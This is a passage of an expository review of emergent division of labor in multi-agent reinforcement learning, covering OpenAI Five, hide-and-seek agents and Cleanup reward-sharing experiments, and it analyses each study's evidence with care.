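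In the main training run, which lasted ten months, Berner and colleagues raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0. They later trained a second system from scratch with the final version of the code. In this rerun they raised team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8, starting about 13 days in. They had planned to reach 1.0 but stopped after two months because the new system already won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Reaching that level of skill therefore didn't require a fully shared reward. We can't tell from this comparison whether 0.8 is better than 1.0, because the rerun also avoided the many changes to the game and the network that had interrupted the main run.

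Team spirit (τ) started low because of the credit assignment problem. If the five heroes' raw rewards vary independently and by equal amounts, then at τ = 0.3 teammates' rewards add about a sixth as much fluctuation to a hero's reward as the hero's own raw reward does. At τ = 1 they add twice as much, which makes the hero's own good move much harder to detect.

Early training results fit this explanation. Berner and colleagues measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 105, and the version that beat OG 254. Up to a score of about 125, agents learned fastest with a team spirit of 0. By 150 and 175, a value of 0.5 was best. The researchers expected 1.0 to be best later but did not run that experiment.

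The team spirit experiments measured how fast skill improved, not whether the heroes took on different roles, so they don't fully support the description in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) of team spirit as central to how OpenAI Five learned to work as a team. OpenAI's researchers also briefly chose team spirit at random for each game and let the network observe it, hoping to get both selfish and selfless games, but they decided that this was not helping.

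### Abilities and scripts

The rules of the game fix what each hero can do, which strongly affects a team's chance of winning. At a public match in August 2018, OpenAI (2018) had its program choose the heroes for two games, and the network's predicted chance of winning before play was 95% in one and 76.2% in the other. For a third game, the audience picked a deliberately bad line-up. The predicted chance fell to 2.9%, and the program lost. The same network played all three games, but its skill could not make up for heroes that worked badly together.

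Hand-written rules set the order in which heroes improved their abilities and bought equipment. Every hero had a fixed shopping list, which the researchers varied at random during training by removing items and adding others that people often buy for that hero. According to Berner and colleagues, this was the system's only use of data from human games. It mattered for roles because a shopping list reflects people's ideas about what a hero is for. A hero could learn to collect more gold than human players would give it, but it could not learn to choose different equipment.

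A script also determined which heroes bought wards and other items for the team. It used predictions from a small additional network, which took each copy's memory as input and predicted where that copy's hero would rank among its teammates in total wealth at the end of the game. Berner and colleagues based the rule on human play, in which the poorest heroes traditionally buy these items.

The predictor was trained on 30-second pieces of games, most of which end long before the final ranking is known. For those pieces, the researchers used the predictor's own estimate at the end of the piece as the correct answer. Information from the last minutes of a game thus gradually spread back to the beginning. Training the predictor did not change the network that played the game. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, used the same technique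 for other forecasts, including which buildings each hero would soon attack.

Programmers wrote the rule that the poorest heroes buy the wards, so a poor support buying wards in these games is not evidence that the network learned the custom. But which heroes were poorest depended on their abilities and on how the network had learned to play. The rule could also slightly reinforce itself, since a hero that pays for wards has less gold left for its own equipment.

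By contrast, the network placed the wards itself. At first a single output determined both where a hero walked and where it put a ward, and heroes often dropped wards in the direction they were walking. OpenAI split the output in two so that training could adjust each separately.

### A penalty for leaving the lane

At one stage of the project, all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came. This brought quick rewards but gave up the gold and experience in the other two lanes. Like the two stuck cooks, the heroes could improve only by changing together.

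The researchers responded by randomly assigning each hero to one or more lanes at the start of each training game and penalizing it for leaving them until a randomly chosen time. A hero outside its assigned lanes lost 0.15 points per second, or 9 points per minute, before any sharing, compared with the 5 points each hero received for winning.

A penalty of this size could push heroes apart, but the lane assignments were random, so the network could not learn from them that carries belong in one lane and supports in another. At most, they gave it experience of games in which the team had spread out, and it still had to learn which heroes did best in which lane.

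Even that help may have been unnecessary, because Berner and colleagues found little benefit when they compared training with and without the assignments. Other changes to the system or longer training may have been enough to solve the original problem. They report the effect on skill but not whether heroes trained without assignments still clustered together.

By the time of the OG match, the heroes opened the game much as human players do. In *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019), an analysis of the recorded games, the Dota 2 statistics site Dotabuff describes one hero in the middle lane and two or three in a side lane. The network learned this arrangement without copying human games, though the penalty may have helped.

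OpenAI Five moved heroes across the map much more often than human players, who usually stay in their lanes for most of the early game. Dotabuff noticed that both cores and supports would leave a lane to join an attack elsewhere whenever the attack looked likely to succeed. If two heroes share a lane and one leaves, the other can still collect the experience there, so the team loses little. OpenAI Five had no script for who should go. Some heroes held lanes while others attacked, but the same hero might do both within a few minutes.

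### Who got the gold

OpenAI Five departed from custom most noticeably in how it treated supports. In June 2018 OpenAI reported that its program gave them a lot of early gold and experience. OpenAI explained that this made the team's damage peak sooner, so the team could win fights and finish the game quickly. The custom of giving priority to the carry helps the team mainly late in the game, so it is less useful if the game ends early.

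However, the version that OpenAI observed in June played a simpler game. According to OpenAI's later list of restrictions, both teams had to use the same five heroes, each team had five invulnerable couriers to deliver its equipment, and nobody could place wards. Supports therefore had one less thing to spend gold on and one less job to do, and the best way to divide the gold may well have been different too.

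OpenAI Five still spread its gold unusually evenly in April 2019, when wards were back and each team had a single, vulnerable courier. The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019) reports that the richest and poorest heroes on OpenAI Five's team were just over 7,000 gold apart in net worth at the end of the 38-minute first game against OG, compared with more than 18,000 on OG's team. Human supports often hold back so that a carry can land the killing blow and collect the reward, but any OpenAI Five hero, support or carry, who could finish off an enemy did so.

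The comparison covers only one game and is skewed by the result. A team that wins most of its fights earns extra gold for everyone who takes part, including supports, and The Game Haus suggests that this explains some of the difference. But Dotabuff saw the same pattern early in the games, before the result was settled. Supports on human teams often fall far behind in levels, and Dotabuff found none that had.

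Berner and colleagues write that, as training went on, OpenAI Five began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as people do. This is compatible with it sharing resources more evenly than human teams, since it could move towards the human pattern during training without reaching it. Dotabuff did see inequality grow over the course of each game, though never as far as on a human team.

The curvature results of Amir and colleagues suggest why a team might share gold early and concentrate it later. That policy would be best if the first few purchases make any hero much stronger, while later purchases mostly help the carry. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody measured how much each hero's strength grew with its gold.

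OG's Jesse Vainikka, who plays as JerAx, gave another reason in LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI*. He said that when every hero has its equipment, stopping one is not enough to stop the team. He thought the habit of cores collecting gold while supports go without was not right for every game. His argument resembles the case for having cooks who can each do every job when one of them might drop out.

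Some readers who commented on Dotabuff's analysis were less convinced, because OpenAI Five and its opponents could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. They argued that the missing heroes included several that can hold off a group attack long enough for a conventional carry to become rich. If so, the even distribution may have been a good strategy for the restricted game, but not for Dota 2 as professionals play it.

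The reward may also have encouraged early spending. To stop the late game from dominating training, Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so a unit of gold earned 20 minutes into a game counted 36% as much as one earned at the start. They acknowledge that their choice of rewards probably influenced the style of play. In a smaller experiment, they rewarded only winning and losing, and the resulting system reached a skill score of 155. It played the early game less effectively but learned to coordinate fights towards the end. They do not report how it divided its gold, which would have helped test whether the points for gold and experience explain the treatment of supports.

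### Roles that follow the hero

Once the system could play more heroes, the researchers drew each training team at random from the available pool, so the copy of the network that controlled a carry in one game might control a support in the next. All five copies had the same parameters, so any lasting role depended on the hero and the situation rather than on which copy was playing.

Random teams often lack the usual mix of roles. If 6 of the 17 heroes are natural supports, only 40% of the 6,188 possible teams of five contain exactly two supports, the standard number in human play, and about 7% contain none. The network had to learn to play all of these teams, so a fixed rule for each hero, such as "this one never takes gold", would have worked badly. A hero that should leave gold to a carry in one team might be the best available carry in another. The ward-buying script could work with any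 team, because every team has a poorest hero.

When OpenAI Five could choose its heroes, it calculated its chance of winning for every possible pairing of line-ups, almost five million in all, and picked the heroes that gave it the best chance against the opponent's strongest replies. It did not try to assemble a conventional team, and no rule required it to include a carry or a support.

A hero's abilities limit its role without fully determining it, and human players, too, can fit one hero to more than one job. *Role Identification for Accurate Analysis in Dota 2* points out that people play the same hero differently depending on the role the team needs, which makes players' statistics hard to compare. Berner and colleagues mention that OpenAI Five used one hero, Riki, very differently from human players.

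In early training, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20% compared with the usual 17. But when OpenAI tried a pool of up to 25 in the full system, the heroes reached roughly the level of the top 5% of human players and did not improve fast enough to be ready for professionals by April 2019. OpenAI suggested possible reasons, including too small a network and too little training time for the added heroes. Flexible roles may need little extra training at first but much more to perfect.

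Training randomized the heroes, but every teammate was a copy of the same network. Even so, the program played with human teammates better than OpenAI expected.

### The comparisons that are missing

OpenAI Five shows that copies of one network can divide a long and complicated task without a script for who takes the gold or who leaves a lane. This single example can't establish why the heroes behaved as they did, because their abilities, shopping lists, rewards and training all acted together. Berner and colleagues say that the size and cost of their experiments made it impractical to test every part of the system separately, and the tests they did run measured skill rather than how the heroes divided the work.

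Dotabuff attributed OpenAI Five's win over OG mainly to correct split-second decisions in fights, so the win doesn't show that OpenAI Five's way of sharing gold was better than the human way. A team with that advantage in fights might have won with a conventional carry too. To find out, researchers would have had to train or constrain a second team to favor its carry, leave everything else the same, and have the two teams play each other.

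The researchers could have made an easier comparison by giving the final system and the rerun identical line-ups and recording which heroes became rich. The rerun used the same heroes and scripts as the final system but started from new random parameters, so if the gold had gone to different heroes, that would have suggested that some of the roles were conventions. Berner and colleagues compared the two systems' skill and their predictions of who would win, but did not report how either one divided its gold.

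## How the hiders in hide-and-seek shared out boxes and ramps

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. The hiders had identical abilities and received exactly the same reward, whereas OpenAI Five's heroes had different abilities, followed scripts when buying equipment, and shared rewards only partly for much of their training. The hiders still often did different jobs, though the evidence for this comes mainly from descriptions of individual games.

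### The rules

One to three hiders play against a team of seekers in an arena with randomly generated rooms and walls. Each game has three to nine boxes and two ramps, which agents on either team can move or lock in place. Neither team can unlock an object that the other has locked.

A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, called the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and nobody gets any reward. At each later step, every hider gets +1 if the seekers can't see any hiders and −1 if they can see at least one. The seekers get the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area. Agents get nothing for touching boxes or ramps, whereas the Overcooked cooks got bonuses for useful steps.

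Because the hiders share a reward, even a perfectly hidden hider loses a point whenever a seeker spots its teammate, so it has as much reason to shelter the teammate as itself. It can also do nothing and still benefit from a fort that the other hiders build.

According to OpenAI's post about the experiment, each agent acts independently, using only its own observations and memory. It gets no information about objects that are behind it or out of sight. Two hiders in different rooms may therefore know quite different things about the game, whereas OpenAI Five's heroes saw nearly everything their teammates saw.

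### Six stages of strategy

Baker and colleagues used the same network for every agent on both teams, so it learned both to build forts and to break into them. The teams developed their strategies in turns, each countering the other's latest one.

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts by pushing boxes into doorways or against walls and locking them there. By about 100 million games, the seekers had learned to drag a ramp to the fort and climb in. The hiders then started using the preparation phase to take the ramps away or lock them. The seekers responded with "box surfing", which exploits a quirk of the simulated physics. A seeker climbs a ramp onto a box and then moves the box across the arena while standing on it. In the sixth stage, the hiders locked the boxes as well, so the seekers could no longer surf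 on them.

The hiders can share work in three of these stages: building the fort, dealing with the ramps and locking the boxes. A lone hider could do all of it with enough time, but two hiders can do more in the same 96 steps because they can work in different places.

Learning to deal with the ramps also took a lot of training data. OpenAI reports that runs with the two smallest batch sizes (the amount of experience used for each network update) never reached that stage in the number of games allowed.

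### Who took the ramp and who blocked the door

Baker and colleagues report that hiders in teams of two or three often bring separate boxes to the fort. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* adds that they learned to pass boxes to one another to block exits quickly. Baker and colleagues show both kinds of cooperation in one game, where one hider brings in the ramp while the other passes that hider a box. In another example, a third hider builds a trap.

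According to the World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019), there often wasn't enough time for both hiders to look for ramps, so one prepared the fort while the other went on "ramp patrol". This happened in some games, but the article doesn't give a count.

The theory of Amir and colleagues may explain why the hiders would split up. One hider can lock a ramp alone, so a second hider at the same ramp adds nothing, while one unlocked ramp may be enough to let the seekers in.

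As in the Overcooked kitchen, copies of one network can divide the work just because they are in different positions, for example if each hider heads for the nearest loose object. The hiders also don't need to predict each other, because one that finds a box in the doorway can go for the ramp no matter who moved the box. Passing a box looks more like anticipation, but the receiving hider might only be reacting to a box that has come within reach. The recorded games aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

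### Why a count of locked boxes wouldn't be enough

Teams of hiders that behave very differently can lock almost the same number of boxes, so counting locked boxes is not a reliable way to measure how well they share the work.

One reason is that the number of boxes is limited. If a lone hider already locks most of them, its teammates can add little, however well they cooperate.

If hiders ignored each other and each locked any given box with probability p, a team of n would lock a share 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of the boxes on average. With p = 0.72, that is 72% for one hider, 92% for two and 98% for three.

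Suppose a lone hider would spend a fifth of its working time on ramps and the rest on boxes, locking 72% of them. With a strict division of labor in a team of two, one hider would handle only ramps and the other only boxes. Working at the same rate, the hider on boxes would lock 90% of them. A third hider, also working on boxes, would be more than enough to lock the rest.

| | Locked by one hider | Locked by two | Locked by three | Output per hider with two | Output per hider with three |
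|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders who ignore each other (invented example) | 72% | 92% | 98% | 46% | 33% |
| One hider on ramps, the rest on boxes (invented example) | 72% | 90% | 100% | 45% | 33% |

In both examples, a team of three hiders locks less than half as many boxes per hider as a lone hider does. The teammates may be duplicating each other's work, but they may also be dividing it, since a hider who spends the whole preparation phase on ramps locks no boxes.

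Output per hider could also fall because a lone hider presumably locks the nearest boxes first, so added teammates would be left with boxes that take longer to reach. Hiders may also get in each other's way, or a larger team may need a bigger fort that takes longer to build.

The games in which hiders visibly do different things are therefore better evidence for division of labor than a box count would be.

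### Nothing ties a hider to a job

The hiders could divide the work in every game without any one hider specializing. Agents start each game in random positions, so the hider nearest the ramp in one game may be the farthest from it in the next. All the hiders also run the same network, which treats the other agents as an unordered set, with no fixed places in its input for a "first" and a "second" teammate.

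If position and chance decide who takes the ramp, the hiders are like the forgetful pair in the two-job game, who divided the work in every game without specializing. It's hard to say what "the same hider" would mean across games, since the hiders are copies that differ only in memory and position, and both are reset each game.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents with separate networks. These agents went through the same six stages, so none of the six strategies requires a shared network. They needed more games, probably because each network learned only from its own agent's experience. The separate networks could have become lasting specialists, with one always going for the ramps and another always building, but Baker and colleagues didn't measure whether each network kept to a job.

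### Later versions of the game

Several groups have since rebuilt the game, mostly to study something else. *AutoDIME* (2022), a method for generating training environments automatically, used a small version with one room, two hiders and two seekers. The first four stages reappeared, up to hiders dragging the ramp inside their barricade. The paper tracked the stages by the hiders' reward and by how far the ramps moved in total, which doesn't show who moved them.

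Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, let the agents fly and removed the ramps, which flying agents don't need. Their hiders, trained alone and in pairs, also learned to block doors and windows. But they were also rewarded for each opening they closed and practiced on four levels of increasing difficulty, so this is weak evidence that fort building arises from the hiding reward alone. Kamal and colleagues say their hiders learned to do this in 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in the original. The original figure counts whole games of 240 steps each, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

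The most recent version, in *AgentGarten* (2026), replaces untrained networks with a pretrained model that receives a rendered camera view of the arena and acts by writing short programs. After each round of five games, the agents write down lessons for the next. Hiders were building shelters by round 4, and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10. *AgentGarten* warns against treating this as a direct comparison of learning speed, since the model had already learned about ramps and walls in pretraining. The experiment can't test division of labor because it has only one hider and one seeker, but it does show that a hider can build a fort without help.

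### Measurements that would settle it

The basic record would list which hider moved or locked each object in every game, and when. Researchers could use it to calculate how much the hiders' mixes of actions differed within a game and how often two hiders went for the same box. They would also need to record the share of boxes locked, because a team that has locked everything can't show any further benefit from cooperation. Using far more boxes than any team could lock would remove that limit.

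To find out whether hiders respond to each other, researchers could run many games from the same starting layout, with chance in the agents' actions making the games differ. They could then pair a hider's record from one game with its teammate's record from another. The hiders in these artificial pairs would have the same starting positions as real teammates but wouldn't be reacting to each other. If real teammates go for the same box less often than the artificial pairs, they are adjusting to each other during the game. If they do so just as often, their starting positions probably explain most of how they divide the boxes.

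Specialization needs a different test, which is only useful when the hiders have separate networks. Researchers would play each layout twice, swapping the two hiders' starting positions the second time. If the same network goes for the ramp both times, it has specialized in ramps. If the hider starting in a particular position goes for the ramp whichever network controls it, the networks are interchangeable, at least for that job.

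The small versions of the game would be a good place to begin. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) uses one with two hiders, one room, one box and one ramp. The hiders have two obvious jobs, blocking the door and keeping the ramp from the seeker. This is much like the two-job game, except that a quick hider might manage both jobs. Varying the length of the preparation phase would show whether the hiders split the jobs only when neither has time to do both.

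Even the full game no longer takes much computing power to train. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues rebuilt it to run at 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics card, as described in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (2023). From that speed, they estimate that the 115 billion steps needed for all the stages would take about a day and a half, with the first forts and ramp use appearing in under four hours. Ten complete runs with different starting values would therefore take about two weeks on one card.

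## Experiments that vary who shares the reward and how large the team is

The hiders in hide-and-seek always shared their reward fully, so we can't tell from their games how much the sharing contributed to their roles. A game called Cleanup allows a more direct test, because researchers can change only whose points count towards whose reward. The main experiments of this kind date from 2022 and 2023, and researchers have since mostly looked for ways around the problems these experiments revealed.

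### A river and an orchard

Cleanup takes place on a grid with a river on one side and an apple orchard on the other. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning the river. Agents remove waste from the river with a cleaning beam. No apples grow while waste covers 40% or more of the river. Below that level, the chance that an apple appears at each spot in the orchard rises linearly as waste falls, reaching 5% per step when the river is clean. Waste keeps building up, so someone has to keep cleaning for apples to grow.

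An agent that earns points only for its own apples does best by staying in the orchard while others clean, which is known as free-riding. If every agent does this, no apples grow and they all get nothing.

### Six agents, four ways of sharing

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, put six agents in the game and divided them into teams of equal size. Each agent learned only from its own experience, and its reward was the average of its team's points. They trained each arrangement eight times. The table shows the most common result, along with what an agent receives when it picks an apple and when an agent on another team picks one.

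| Arrangement | Own or teammate's apple | Another team's apple | Usual split | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team of six | 1/6 | – | 4 cleaners, 2 pickers | High |
| Two teams of three | 1/3 | 0 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers | Highest |
| Three teams of two | 1/2 | 0 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers | Highest |
| Six individuals | 1 (own only) | 0 | 1 cleaner, 5 pickers | Low |

The six individuals mostly free-rode on a single cleaner, who couldn't keep the river clean enough for many apples to grow. A measure of how differently the agents behave would still detect two roles. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which tests language models in a version of Cleanup, also tracks the total waste cleared, because having few cleaners can mean either efficient specialization or free-riding.

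Surprisingly, six agents with a fully shared reward did worse than teams whose interests partly conflicted. The six had no reason to free-ride, but too many of them worked in the river. In two of the eight runs they settled on three cleaners and three pickers, which was still one more cleaner than the smaller teams used. Changing the waste threshold or the apples' growth rate didn't affect which arrangements did best.

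Some free-riding remained in the smaller teams. With three pairs and only two cleaners, one pair must have two pickers. If every picker collects the same number of apples, each member of that pair earns twice as much as an agent in the other two pairs. With two teams of three, each team can supply one cleaner and everyone earns the same. Consistent with this, Radke and colleagues found more inequality among the pairs than among the teams of three.

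When the researchers repeated the training, the number of cleaners was fairly predictable, but which agents cleaned was a convention that could change from run to run.

### Mixing selfish, team and group reward

The arrangements in that experiment also differed in what the agents saw, because teammates had the same color. A follow-up removed this difference. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, kept six agents in three pairs throughout and changed only the reward. Each agent received

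R = ψ × (own points) + φ × (pair's average) + ω × (average of all six),

where the three weights add up to 1. The researchers call this set of weights the agent's credo. They tried all 21 combinations in steps of 0.2, with eight runs each.

When each agent received only the average reward of all six (ω = 1), four agents again cleaned and two picked, and the average reward was 230.3 per game. With ψ = 0.2 and ω = 0.8, two agents cleaned and four picked, and the average rose by a third to 305.5. This mixture is the same as a team spirit of 0.8 in OpenAI Five. An agent got 0.33 for each apple it picked and 0.13 for each apple another agent picked, so picking was more attractive than before, but a cleaner still earned a good deal from the four pickers.

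The other four of the five best combinations gave most of the weight to the pair. With ψ = 0.2 and φ = 0.8, two pairs each had a cleaner, and the average was 299.4. With ψ = 0.4 and φ = 0.6, the average fell to 249.8. In the run the researchers describe, only one pair divided the jobs fully, while a second agent cleaned part of the time and otherwise picked apples. The weights may explain the difference, because a cleaner receives 0.4 of each apple its partner picks in the better mixture but only 0.3 in the worse one, where an apple it picks itself is worth 0.7.

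These descriptions of who did what come from single runs that the researchers chose as typical, and they don't match the averages exactly. In the run they describe for ψ = 0.2 and ω = 0.8, four pickers collected about 600 apples each. That would give an average of 400 rather than 305.5, so some of the other runs must have gone worse. The evidence that the mixture helped, which comes from the averages, is therefore stronger than the evidence for how it helped, which comes from single runs.

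### Adding teammates

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) varied the size of the team instead. There was only one team, and each member received the team's average reward.

In Cleanup, teams of two and four did best, with half the agents cleaning and half picking. In the team of four, one cleaner took the top half of the river and the other took the bottom half. A team of three had two cleaners and only one picker, so it earned less per agent. Teams of six consistently had three cleaners and three pickers, but two of the cleaners worked on the same stretch of river. Two cleaners were enough to keep the river clean in the team of four, so the third would have been more useful as a picker.

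Reward per agent was lower in the team of six than in the team of four. The larger team didn't necessarily collect fewer apples in total, but its pickers must have collected fewer each, on average, because half the agents in both teams were pickers.

The researchers measured specialization by the entropy of each agent's policy, which is low when the agent's actions are predictable. Entropy was lowest in teams of two and tended to rise with team size. Entropy is an indirect measure of specialization because agents can be predictable without dividing the work, as when two cooks both only fetch onions.

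They found a similar pattern in two other games. In one, an agent has to visit a "switch" location before anyone can collect a point at a "reward" location, and two other locations are useless. A lone agent earned 25% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 67%. The pair could not have done much better, because random exploration and slips sent agents to the wrong place about a third of the time. Larger teams sent too many agents to the switch and too few to the reward, as with the surplus cleaners. In the other game, Neural MMO, agents earned points by keeping up their supplies of both food and water. A lone agent never learned to do this. In teams of two and four, some agents gathered food and others gathered water, while agents in teams of five and nine got in each other's way.

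Enlarging a team changes the reward, but it also crowds the map and changes how many agents each job needs. The 2022 experiment and the credo study always had six agents, so they are cleaner tests of reward sharing.

### Why sharing helps at first and then hurts

Some sharing helps because it lets agents receive rewards while doing work that earns none directly. An agent that cleans alone gets no reward while cleaning. If it has teammates, one of them may be picking an apple at the same time, and the cleaner gets part of the point. Suppose each teammate independently has a 20% chance of collecting an apple at a given step. The chance that at least one of n − 1 teammates collects one is 1 − 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, which is 20% in a team of two, 49% in a team of four and 67% in a team of six. Radke and colleagues use this argument to prove that a larger team can make an agent more likely to receive a reward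 while doing such work.

The drawback is the one that led OpenAI to start with a low team spirit: teammates' luck also enters the agent's reward. Suppose the team's total is the sum of n agents' results, each with independent random variation of standard deviation σ, and a better choice by one agent would raise the total by δ. The total varies with standard deviation σ√n, so the ratio of signal to noise is

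δ / (σ√n).

The ratio of the improvement δ to the noise falls as 1/√n, where n is the team size. Rewarding agents with the team's average instead of its total doesn't change this ratio, because it divides both δ and the noise by n. An agent can still detect the same improvement by averaging over more games, but the number it needs grows in proportion to n, so an agent in a team of six needs three times as many games as an agent in a pair.

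Radke and colleagues argue the point differently, by proving that the team's average reward varies less as the team grows. They conclude that it eventually gives agents no information about their own actions. Their proof gives the variance of the average as σ²/√n, whereas for independent rewards it is σ²/n, but both shrink to zero as n grows. A small variance isn't a problem in itself, because a learning algorithm can multiply the reward by a constant, but doing so can't reverse the fall in the signal relative to the noise.

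Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, argue that in a team of N agents, the variance of an agent's learning signal is roughly a constant from its own exploration plus N − 1 times a constant from the other agents. To address this, they add a second signal from an engineering model that specifies what an efficient system looks like, such as evenly loaded servers. With this signal, as many as 1,500 agents learned within about 10 episodes on average. Most games don't have the kind of model this method requires.

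Noise does not always grow with team size. According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), if trainers can return a team of language models to the same decision and continue several times from each alternative, the noise depends on the number of continuations and how much their results vary, not on the number of agents. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) subtract an estimate of what the system would have earned without a given agent's answer. With nine agents, this led to faster learning than a shared reward, but with three they found no difference.

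The Cleanup results fit the noise argument reasonably well. If all six agents' points vary equally and independently, then under full sharing the other five add 2.2 times as much fluctuation to an agent's reward as its own points do. The figure is 1.4 in teams of three, 1 in pairs, and 0.9 with ψ = 0.2 and ω = 0.8. All three arrangements beat full sharing. Agents who share nothing avoid this noise but have little reason to clean.

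Still, noise alone doesn't explain why teams ended up with too many cleaners rather than too few. Radke and colleagues suggest in the credo study that the four cleaners already earned enough from two busy pickers that they never learned to pick. Giving agents a small selfish share both reduces the noise and makes picking more attractive, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Fines and payments between selfish agents

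In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) got selfish learners to divide the work by letting them take from and give to each other. Each agent on a grid repeatedly chooses a job and learns which one earns it the most reward. In one of the two games, foragers and hunters bring in food. Hunting earns more, but only if enough neighbors hunt too. Cleaners stop waste from building up and soldiers protect their neighbors from raids, but neither job earns any reward.

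Without sanctions, every agent became a forager. The researchers then gave the whole group rules for which jobs would reward or punish which others. In a setting with moderate waste and raids, for example, one successful set of rules had hunters take 2.28 units from foragers and give 0.57 to cleaners and 0.42 to soldiers. Under rules like these, agents who cared only about their own income filled all the necessary jobs.

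The researchers compared these groups with groups in which each agent tried to maximize the average payoff of itself and its neighbors. That is close to a shared reward, although each agent averages over a slightly different neighborhood. Groups of these averaging agents did better than selfish agents without sanctions but worse than selfish agents with sanctions. Only groups in which an algorithm assigned the jobs directly did better than the sanctioning groups.

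The experiment still used a common goal to choose the rules. They started out random, and the program kept a change only if it raised the group's average payoff, after a small penalty for each additional rule. The agents also had no choice about whether to punish or reward. The experiment therefore shows that individual learners don't need a shared reward if something else selects good rules for the group, but not that selfish agents would invent and enforce those rules themselves. The search for rules also failed often in two of the five versions of the other game, which is about grazing a common pasture. Only 4 of 30 searches in one version and 7 of 30 in the other found rules that kept the pasture alive.

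*Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes RESVO, a method in which each agent learns what fraction of its reward to give to each of the others. It adjusts these fractions according to how the recipients' changed behavior affects its own reward. In Cleanup with two agents, one became the picker and kept giving the other part of its reward for cleaning.

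In a game with three agents, two must pull a lever so that the third can leave through a door and collect 10 points. The lever-pullers paid the agent at the door, even though that agent collected the points. Li and colleagues suggest that the payments settled who would take the door, after which the other roles followed. The payments almost stopped once the agents had learned their roles, so an established division of labor may not need the incentives that helped create it.

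With ten agents in a larger version of Cleanup, RESVO earned about twice as much as LIO, an earlier method in which agents also learn to give each other incentives. The incentives were only part of the reason. RESVO also gives each agent a description of its role, trains it to behave consistently with that role, and limits the number of distinct roles, which the researchers set to two for Cleanup. A limit of three or four also worked, but reward dropped when the limit was much too high or too low. Two other methods that learn incentives left the river dirty in the two-agent game. Both improved in the ten-agent game when Li and colleagues added RESVO's role components, which suggests that incentives alone may not be enough.

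### Leaders among three box-pushers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, looked for a different kind of role, the leader. They trained three agents to push a box around obstacles to a target within 50 steps. For every pair of agents, they calculated how strongly a small change in one agent's position or speed would alter the other's action. An agent's score is its total influence on the others minus their total influence on it, and the agent with the highest score counts as the leader.

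With the target at the top left, the agent that started directly behind the box led for steps 0 to 11, while the team pushed the box straight up. The agent that started on the right led for steps 12 to 37, as the box moved between two obstacles and turned left. The first agent then led again until the end. When the researchers moved the target to the top right, the agent on the left led during the turn. They repeated the training from six starting values in each of three layouts. In some runs the lead switched between agents, and in others the agent behind the box led throughout. For the top-left target, each pattern occurred in three of the six runs.

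The finding that the leader changes with the stages of the task is more convincing than the finding that a hierarchy exists. Chen and colleagues count any difference between the three scores as a hierarchy, so even untrained networks would almost certainly qualify. The reward also wasn't purely shared, since an agent received 50 points for pushing the box, in addition to points for moving the box closer and 1,000 for reaching the target. The researchers did not vary how the agents shared these points, so the study can't show whether a common goal produced the leaders.

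### Roles without a common reward

Selfish agents can also divide the work without payments or imposed rules. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that in two-agent Cleanup, most of the agents trained with a baseline method settled into a split in which one did most of the cleaning and the other took almost all the apples. Agents trained to care about each other's rewards and about fairness collected significantly more. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compared nine learning methods in Cleanup and found that agents usually split into cleaners and eaters. The cleaners often earned little. The two poorest agents together did 84% of the cleaning under one method and 100% under another.

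Roles can therefore form without a shared reward. In Cleanup, the clearest benefit of sharing is that agents who clean also receive reward, which makes it easier to fill a role that earns none directly.

A shared reward isn't always enough to make a team divide the work well, either. In the game with the switch, agents in large teams came to value all their moves almost equally, so they had little reason to prefer any particular job. In Cleanup, six agents with a fully shared reward did take on roles, but in the wrong proportions.

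Using several times as many games for each update of the agents' networks would help show whether noise caused those proportions. If it did, six agents who share all their reward should move towards two cleaners and four pickers. If they still end up with four cleaners, they are probably stuck in a split that no single agent can improve by changing jobs.

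## Training methods that push teammates towards different roles

Agents that learn together from one reward often end up doing the same thing. *The Emergence of Individuality* (Jiang and Lu, 2021) gives the example of two cameras that share a point for each of two moving targets they capture. One target is closer and slower, so both cameras learn to chase it. Neither is then likely to learn to capture the other target, although capturing both at once would earn more.

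Since about 2020, researchers have developed training methods that favor different behavior among teammates. It's unclear whether teams need these methods, because ordinary training in which all teammates share one network often works about as well.

### A role variable and two extra losses

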